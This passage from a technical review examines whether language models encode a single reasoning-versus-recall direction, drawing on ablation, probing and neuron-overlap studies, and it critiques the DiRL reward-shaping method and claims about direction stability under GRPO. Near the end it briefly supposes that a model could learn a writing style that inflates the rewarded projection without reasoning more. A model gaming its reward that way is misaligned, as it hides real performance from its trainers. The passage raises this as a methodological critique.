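| Reciting memorised web text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
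| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| PopQA | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| TriviaQA | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| TriviaQA with the relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 108% |

Two comparisons are especially informative because they keep most other things the same. The TriviaQA score fell far less when the prompt included an article containing the answer, so the edit mainly harms memory for facts, not the ability to understand the questions. Within MMLU-Pro, which uses the same format throughout, the maths score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

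General damage to the model can't explain the pattern either. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with an earlier method for removing memorised text, which harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text about as much as their edit did. The model still scored 61.0% on GSM8K and 77.9% on PopQA after the earlier method.

The evidence that logic survives is a little weaker than it looks, because the model started out close to chance on some of the logic tasks. It scored 34.8% on tracking three shuffled objects, where guessing gives 33.3%, so its score had almost no room to fall. On formal fallacies, it fell from 54% to 52%, losing half of its margin over the 50% expected from guessing. Boolean expressions, logical deduction and a puzzle about who is lying provide better evidence. The score on the lying puzzle went from 82.4% to 82.8%.

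### Why maths problems are a poor stand-in for reasoning

Hong et al. and Nabi both use GSM8K to test reasoning and PopQA to test recall. However, Merullo et al.'s edit impairs both maths and factual recall but largely preserves logical reasoning. By this measure, maths problems are more like trivia than like other reasoning tasks.

One of their examples, a GSM8K problem about how many sheep three cities have together, suggests why. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Such problems require both a plan and exact calculation, and here the edit damaged only the calculation. A direction that separates GSM8K from PopQA could track planning or calculation. If it tracks calculation, we have no reason to expect it to separate logic puzzles from trivia.

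Arithmetic and factual recall can be fragile in the same way without sharing a mechanism, because they may rely on different narrow, specialised parts of the model. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) compares the 400 most important neurons for different tasks in one layer of GPT-J. Arithmetic and factual recall shared 9 to 10% of these neurons, about the 9.8% expected by chance. Arithmetic written in digits and arithmetic written in words shared 50%.

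Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the components they deleted could be precise machinery for calculation, so the fragility of arithmetic does not show that the model has merely memorised sums. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) supports the calculation reading. It finds a small set of neurons in late layers that handle arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. Removing those neurons quickly degraded arithmetic, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

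Evidence from training data also suggests that reasoning differs from recall. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates how much each training document influences a model's answers. The same documents tended to influence answers to questions that apply the same procedure to different numbers, whereas factual answers depended more on specific, infrequent documents. Arithmetic thus differs from recall, but it also differs from logic, so GSM8K is a poor representative of reasoning in general. Later work can easily miss the difference between arithmetic and logic. For example, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports that the curvature study found "reasoning-like structure" in the high-curvature components, but doesn't mention that arithmetic depends on the low-curvature ones.

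The edit's effect on recall also varied by the type of fact. OLMo-2's accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, but its accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found further divisions within reasoning. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they made small changes that altered the answer, such as replacing 86 + 15 with 86 + 16, and estimated which neurons carried the effect. The top 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

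Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their values from the altered problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The effect was specific in both directions for every domain, which makes it a double dissociation between kinds of reasoning. This result is based on far more data than Fartale and colleagues had.

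Han and colleagues' formal domain includes arithmetic, logic and code, which seems to conflict with Merullo and colleagues' separation of arithmetic from logic. The average across pairs of the 20 formal tasks could hide such a split, because only 36 of the 190 pairs combine arithmetic with logic. The models and methods also differ, so both results could be right. Han and colleagues did not include a factual recall domain, so their results don't show whether it would be as separate from formal reasoning as social reasoning is.

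### Predicting success on trivia and on maths

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, return to directions in activations, but with a different label: whether the model is about to answer correctly. They took activations at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. From TriviaQA, they computed a difference-in-means direction pointing from questions the model got wrong towards those it got right. They then applied this direction unchanged to other datasets, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

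| Test questions | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, held out | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 |

The researchers suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness along different directions. The trivia direction clearly fails on GSM8K, but it predicts success on simple sums about as well as on trivia, which contradicts this division. The boundary seems to lie between short questions and multi-step word problems.

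The way the models answered GSM8K may also explain the failure there. The examples in the prompt gave only final answers, with no working, and the models got 11 to 44% of the problems right. Whether a model can answer correctly without working may have little to do with how it solves such problems step by step. Two other methods also failed on GSM8K, with AUROCs no higher than 0.60: a classifier that used only the question's text, and asking the model how confident it was.

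The activations did contain some information about success on GSM8K. A direction trained on GSM8K predicted success correctly 65 to 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction. So a direction can work on several kinds of question and still miss the information that predicts success on another.

The failure on GSM8K is much weaker evidence that recall and reasoning use different mechanisms. When models replied "I don't know", the question usually scored very low on the trivia direction, so that direction may measure how familiar a question seems. Familiarity helps predict whether a model knows Albert Einstein's birth year, but it is little help in predicting whether the model can work out how many clips Natalia sold in April and May.

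Researchers dispute whether one direction captures even factual correctness. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, argue that it misses part of the signal, because small neural networks beat linear probes in three models. But they trained their probes to detect whether the word "True" or "False" after an answer labelled it correctly. As with the France and Paris questions, this depends on a combination of two things, here the answer's correctness and the added word. A linear probe could therefore fail even if the model stored each along its own direction.

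Wang and colleagues found another difference between recall and reasoning. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes applied before the model started to answer could identify the correct option more easily on two knowledge benchmarks than on two reasoning benchmarks. A direction that separates recall from reasoning might therefore only show whether the model already has an answer. The gap depends on the benchmark, though. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe beat always guessing the most common answer by 69 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions, but by only 22 on BioMixQA, the other knowledge benchmark, which is barely more than the 18 points it gained on LogiQA, a reasoning benchmark.

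### One scale, two mechanisms or several kinds of task

Merullo and colleagues' results form a fairly smooth scale from logic through trivia to arithmetic and then memorised text. This can't be a scale from reasoning to recall, because trivia comes between logic and arithmetic. Hong and colleagues assume in their graded scores that questions differ only in how much reasoning they need. If that were true, one direction could put all the questions in order, and a direction fitted on maths and trivia would place logic puzzles near the maths end.

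If reasoning and recall were separate mechanisms, they would need two dimensions, because a question can rely on both. Suppose a question uses an amount $s$ of reasoning and an amount $r$ of recall, and the direction measures $s-r$. Then copying a sentence ($s=r=0$) gets the same score as a hard history problem ($s=r=1$). Damaging a separate reasoning mechanism should also impair every kind of reasoning, but when Han and colleagues disabled neurons for formal reasoning, accuracy in other domains fell by only 3.0%. Fartale and colleagues' ablations are consistent with two mechanisms, but they are too small to outweigh that result.

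The evidence best fits several distinct kinds of task rather than a single split between reasoning and recall, although no study has compared arithmetic, logic, social reasoning and recall in the same model. If so, a direction fitted on GSM8K and PopQA should still separate those two datasets almost perfectly, because any two kinds of task will differ somewhere in the model's activations. A direction fitted on a different pair, such as logic puzzles and PopQA, should be noticeably different, and the first direction could place logic puzzles on either side of its threshold. We would therefore expect the near-perfect scores in Qwen3-0.6B even if "reasoning" were not a single thing inside the model.

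OLMo-2 7B would be a good model for testing these predictions, because the curvature edit already separates arithmetic from logic in that model. If a direction fitted to separate GSM8K from PopQA also separated logical deduction from PopQA about as well, even after matching for wording and length, the case for a single scale would be much stronger.

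## Using the direction in reinforcement learning, and whether it stays the same

A direction that separates maths from trivia could be useful in training even if it doesn't track reasoning in general. Xia and colleagues used one to adjust rewards in reinforcement learning, and their models scored higher than ordinarily trained ones on every benchmark they report. But they didn't test a random direction, so the gains may not depend on this particular direction. They also kept the direction fixed throughout training. Nabi challenges that choice because the direction differed greatly between Qwen3-0.6B and a version trained with reinforcement learning. Xia and colleagues measured a small rotation in their own models, and the much larger change Nabi found may be partly due to other training.

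### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Xia and colleagues build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's answers to the same prompt. The model samples several answers, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of four answers are correct, they each get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. If only one is correct, it gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the prompt provides no learning signal.

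Training then makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely and those of the other answers less likely. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

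The clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by much more than a fraction $\epsilon$ at a time. The last term is a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from a reference model's.

### How DiRL changes the rewards

A model trained with reinforcement learning may settle on a few kinds of answer, so some methods add a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. Xia and colleagues' method, DiRL (Direction-Aware Reinforcement Learning), gives this bonus only to answers that it classifies as reasoning.

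DiRL first computes a difference-in-means vector $k$ from the starting model's final-layer activations, whereas Hong and colleagues computed one at every layer. The prompts include most of Hong and colleagues' datasets and 7,500 competition problems from MATH. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o's scores to split the MATH problems into reasoning and memory halves, as Hong and colleagues had done with MMLU-Pro. This improves on the original data because both classes now contain many maths problems, and GPT-4o was instructed not to raise a score just because a problem contains numbers. However, Xia and colleagues don't report how well the direction separates the two halves of MATH.

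During training, DiRL averages the activations over all the tokens of an answer and projects the result onto $k$. It labels the answer "reasoning-aligned" if the projection is positive and "memorization-aligned" otherwise.

To measure novelty, DiRL estimates how each answer would change the model. For each token, it takes the output vector of the chosen token and subtracts the average output vector, weighted by the model's probabilities. The result is close to zero when the model was almost certain of the token. DiRL adds these vectors up over the answer, giving more weight to tokens whose activations have a higher projection onto $k$. It then computes the cosine $S_{ij}$ between the totals for answers $i$ and $j$. The novelty of answer $i$ is

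$$\nu_i=\sqrt{\max\Big(1-\sum_{j\in R_i}w_{ij}S_{ij}^2,\ 0\Big)},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{n\neq i}e^{r_n}}$$

where $R_i$ contains the reasoning-aligned answers other than $i$ itself. Correct answers count $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much as wrong ones.

Within each of the two groups, DiRL rescales the novelty scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It adds $\lambda$ times the rescaled score to the reward of a reasoning-aligned answer, and subtracts it from the reward of a memorization-aligned one. It then limits the new rewards to between −3 and 3 and uses them to compute advantages with the usual formula. Xia and colleagues give $\lambda$ as 1.5 in their text but as 1.0 in their table of settings.

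Suppose that a model gives four answers to a prompt. A and B are reasoning-aligned, C and D are memorization-aligned, and A and C are correct. Let the cosine be 0.5 between A and B, 0.2 between C and each of A and B, 0.9 between D and A, and 0.3 between D and B. The only other reasoning-aligned answer for A is B, so

$$\nu_A=\sqrt{1-\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{1}+e^{-1}}\times 0.5^2}=0.987$$

The same calculation for the other answers, with $\lambda$ = 1.5, gives:

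| Answer | Correct? | Aligned with | Novelty | Rescaled | New reward | Advantage in DiRL | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Reasoning | 0.987 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.71 | 1 |
| B | No | Reasoning | 0.940 | 0 | −1 | −0.69 | −1 |
| C | Yes | Memorization | 0.982 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.34 | 1 |
| D | No | Memorization | 0.784 | 0 | −1 | −0.69 | −1 |

C is correct but has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. With $\lambda$ = 1 its advantage would be 0. Xia and colleagues understate this effect when they say that such answers receive smaller rewards. They sample 16 answers per prompt, and in a group of that size a wrong reasoning-aligned answer could receive as much as −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, more than a correct answer like C. DiRL therefore relies heavily on the direction to classify answers correctly. The rescaling also exaggerates small differences, since it turned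 the novelty scores of A and B, 0.987 and 0.940, into 1 and 0.

### Gains without a random-direction control

Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 7,500 MATH problems. The most useful comparison is with G²RL, an earlier method that rewards novelty in a similar way but without a reasoning direction. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct:

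| Benchmark | 1.7B: GRPO | 1.7B: G²RL | 1.7B: DiRL | 4B: GRPO | 4B: G²RL | 4B: DiRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 67.0 | 68.5 | 77.4 | 79.3 | 83.0 |
| AMC | 37.6 | 40.5 | 43.6 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 17.0 | 19.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 18.3 |
| GPQA | 22.7 | 23.2 | 25.8 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 39.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 34.6 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

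DiRL beat G²RL by 1.2 to 3.1 points with the smaller model and by 2.6 to 6.9 points with the larger one. G²RL was the best of the other methods in every comparison except MATH500 with the 4B model, where EVOL-RL was the best of them with a score of 79.5.

The larger model's gains are big enough to take seriously, but the smaller model's are less certain because Xia and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 1.3 points is less than half a problem. GPQA questions have four options, so the smaller model's 25.8% is about chance. Xia and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ using results on AIME 2025, which favours DiRL on that benchmark.

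Xia and colleagues also tested the models on GSM-Symbolic's altered maths problems. DiRL scored 77% with the smaller model and 93% with the larger, 10 and 8 points above the best rival shown. On the most heavily altered version, its lead shrank to 1 point with the smaller model and 4 with the larger. They call this version particularly informative about reasoning, so a method that specifically strengthened reasoning should probably have its largest lead there.

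Performance dropped in each of four further experiments that removed part of DiRL. One gave all tokens equal weight, another measured novelty against the whole group of answers, a third compared memorization-aligned answers only with one another, and the fourth rewarded novelty the same way in both kinds of answer. None replaced the direction with a random one or re-estimated it during training. The experiments suggest that dividing the answers into two sets helps, but not that the sets have to correspond to reasoning and memorization.

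To be a fair control, each random vector would need its own threshold, set to put the same share of answers on each side as DiRL's own direction does. With a threshold of zero, all the answers to a prompt might fall on the same side, because activations have a large component in common. If every answer is memorization-aligned, the novelty scores are 0 and DiRL becomes plain GRPO.

### From prompts to answers

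Xia and colleagues compute the direction at the last token of each prompt but use it to classify whole answers, which can be more than 8,000 tokens long. They don't test whether it separates reasoned answers from memorised ones. Because the final layer's activations directly determine the next-word scores, the direction may partly reflect how answers to maths problems and trivia questions usually begin. An answer could then score highly because of its wording.

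DiRL's threshold of zero is also a problem because, as with the signs that Hong and colleagues reported, zero may not lie between the two classes unless the researchers first subtract the overall mean. Xia and colleagues don't describe doing this. Both questions in the toy model have positive projections, so DiRL would call both reasoning-aligned.

The results on AIME 2025 suggest that the threshold may be in the wrong place. Even after training with DiRL, only 40% of the smaller model's answers and 60% of the larger model's were reasoning-aligned. Yet most of the smaller model's answers probably did not come from memory, since the competition problems were new and only 7.3% of its answers were correct.

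Xia and colleagues emphasise that these shares are higher than G²RL's 35.8% and 45.8%. But DiRL favours answers with positive projections, so a higher share shows that training changed the projection as intended and isn't independent evidence of more reasoning.

The meaning of a projection can also change as the text gets longer. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples, the probe's scores reversed. Even with probes trained to withstand this trick, scores still reversed on questions about a conversation's topic, but changed little on general questions. Maths answers may not cause such a large change, but the experiment shows why a direction learned from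 prompts needs to be tested on answers.

### Whether the penalty keeps the direction fixed

Xia and colleagues compute the direction only once. They argue that GRPO's penalty limits how far the model drifts, which preserves the geometry of its activations. The penalty depends only on output probabilities, though, and these can stay the same while the activations rotate. Suppose that a rotation matrix $Q$ turns both the final activation $h$ and the output matrix $W$. The word scores don't change:

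$$(QW)^\top(Qh)=W^\top Q^\top Q\,h=W^\top h$$

The penalty on this change is zero, even though the direction has rotated from $k$ to $Qk$, which could be at right angles to $k$. There is no obvious reason why training would produce such a rotation, but the penalty wouldn't prevent it. The low learning rate is a more plausible reason than the penalty for the direction to stay the same.

The direction stayed nearly fixed in the DiRL experiments. The researchers recomputed it at each checkpoint, and by the end it had turned by 5.75° in the 1.7B model (cosine 0.995) and 4.86° in the 4B model (cosine 0.996). They also used the original direction to classify prompts from the updated models' activations. Accuracy went from 0.926 to 0.924 in the smaller model and stayed above 0.84 in the larger one. Nabi is therefore wrong to say that DiRL's design assumes this stability without directly testing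 it.

### A much larger change in Qwen3-0.6B

Nabi ran the 400 length-matched questions through Qwen3-0.6B and a public checkpoint that someone else had trained with GRPO on GSM8K. At each layer, Nabi calculated the cosine between the two models' difference-in-means directions. It averaged 0.453, an angle of 63°, and reached its lowest value of 0.173 near layer 15. The cosine between the probe-weight directions had almost the same average, 0.445.

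Nabi also measured representation drift, which compares the two models' activations for the same question without using the labels. At layer $l$ it is

$$\text{drift}_l=1-\frac{1}{400}\sum_x\cos\big(h_l^{\text{base}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{GRPO}}(x)\big)$$

Drift was 0.013 at layer 1 and 0.511 at layer 28, the last layer, and averaged 0.241. Yet a new probe on the GRPO model still had an AUROC of 1.00, with two errors in 400. Nabi concludes that GRPO preserved the information but reorganised its geometry.

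The average cosine of 0.453 is well below 1 but much higher than unrelated directions would give, so much of the original direction survived. The cosine between random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, as *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes. For 1,024 dimensions this is 0.031, which puts the average more than 14 standard deviations above 0 and even the lowest value more than 5. For comparison, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) finds cosines of about 0.5 between steering directions for the same property only two layers apart in one model.

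The new probe's success shows that some direction still separates the questions, but not whether the old one does. In the earlier example with class averages 8 standard deviations apart, a direction at a cosine of 0.453 to the new difference in means would have an AUROC of 0.995, and one at a cosine of 0.173 would still have an AUROC of 0.84. So the old direction might still classify the questions almost perfectly at many layers. Nabi doesn't report how well it does, although the saved directions and activations would make this easy to test. The test should also use the old threshold, because DiRL keeps its threshold fixed and a shift that affected every question equally wouldn't change the AUROC.

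Nabi argues that the drift confirms the rotation because both follow the same pattern across layers, but they do so only in the first half of the model. After layer 15, the directions become more similar again, while drift keeps growing and peaks at the last layer. A shift shared by all questions could explain part of this. In the toy model, adding 10 to the third entry of every activation changes (4, 4, 2) to (4, 4, 12), a drift of 0.30, but leaves the difference in means unchanged.

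### What the GRPO checkpoint started from

It is also unclear whether GRPO caused the whole change. The *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger* lists Qwen3-0.6B as the checkpoint's starting point. According to Qwen, its developer, Qwen3-0.6B has already had further training after pretraining, while a separate model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, has had only pretraining.

Nabi calls the starting model a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation", which could mean either Qwen3-0.6B-Base or the ordinary Qwen3-0.6B. If Nabi used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the comparison includes all of Qwen's later training as well as GRPO. But Nabi's page for another checkpoint, Open Post-Training System's *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, lists the ordinary Qwen3-0.6B as its "Base Model", so Nabi may use "base" to mean the starting point.

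The GRPO training seems too light to explain such a large rotation. According to the model card, it raised accuracy on GSM8K's test set from 56.33% to 60.65%. Some of Nabi's questions may have been in the training data, because the GSM8K pool has 7,473 questions, the same number as GSM8K's training set. If so, GRPO could have changed the activations for those questions more than for other maths problems.

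### Other evidence on whether directions survive training

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) ran the test that Nabi left out, using a direction that separates unsafe from safe requests. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation). The direction turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

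Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". During distillation, most of them rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more. Nabi has no baseline of this kind and acknowledges that the rotation might therefore not be specific to reasoning and recall.

A preliminary run by Tsatsos included models trained only with reinforcement learning. Their safety direction hardly moved, with cosines of at least 0.999. Tsatsos cautions that these models changed too little to support conclusions about reinforcement learning in general. The results are still consistent with Xia and colleagues' measurements. Nabi's average rotation of 63° is larger than what Tsatsos found even after distillation.

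The cosine also depends on whether the activations are scaled first. In one of Tsatsos's models, the cosine on unscaled activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts, because a few entries with very large values dominated it. Tsatsos therefore divided each entry by its standard deviation before calculating cosines. Neither Nabi nor Xia and colleagues describe doing this, which is another reason to trust the old direction's accuracy on new activations more than the cosine.

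Other studies also find that reinforcement learning changes activations less than other training does. *PRISM* (2026) uses centered kernel alignment, which measures whether inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in another. The score stayed above 0.998 after reinforcement learning, whereas an earlier stage of training lowered it to about 0.63 at the final layer on GSM8K prompts. On a related measure, *RL's Razor* (2025) reports a similarity to the original model of 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Rotating all the activations together would not change these scores, so they can't rule out the rotation Nabi reports.

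*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) avoids this problem by tracking fixed features through 13 GRPO checkpoints. Only about ten features changed substantially, and those that grew stronger mainly concerned formatting and the scaffolding of written reasoning. The largest change in a feature's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. This increase matches the growth of Nabi's drift towards the last layer, but not the large rotation in the middle of the model.

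How much a direction changes during post-training also depends on what it represents. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) reports that the truthfulness direction is very similar before and after post-training and still works for steering, while the refusal direction changes and transfers less well.

The token position may matter too. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied models judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. From the middle layers on, swapping activations between versions of a model carried over the effect of post-training at positions after the text, but not within the text itself. Nabi used only the last token of the formatted prompt, so the direction may have changed less at the words of the question.

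### Useful in training, or permanent in the model

Nabi points out that a fixed direction can be a useful training signal even if it isn't a permanent feature of the model. It only has to classify answers usefully until training ends. Nabi suggests re-estimating the direction during training, but this would make little difference to DiRL if the direction turns by only 5 or 6 degrees.

Stability also does not show that the direction represents reasoning, since a direction for prompt length could be just as stable. Replacing DiRL's direction with random directions, or with one for prompt length, would show whether DiRL's gains depend on the contrast between reasoning and memory.

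The direction could also stop separating reasoning from recall in answers while still separating them in prompts. Because DiRL rewards some answers for having positive projections, a model might learn a writing style that produces positive projections without reasoning more. Xia and colleagues' stability tests wouldn't detect this, because the tests classify prompts. A better test would check, before and after training, whether answers with high projections come from problems the model can still solve when the numbers change.
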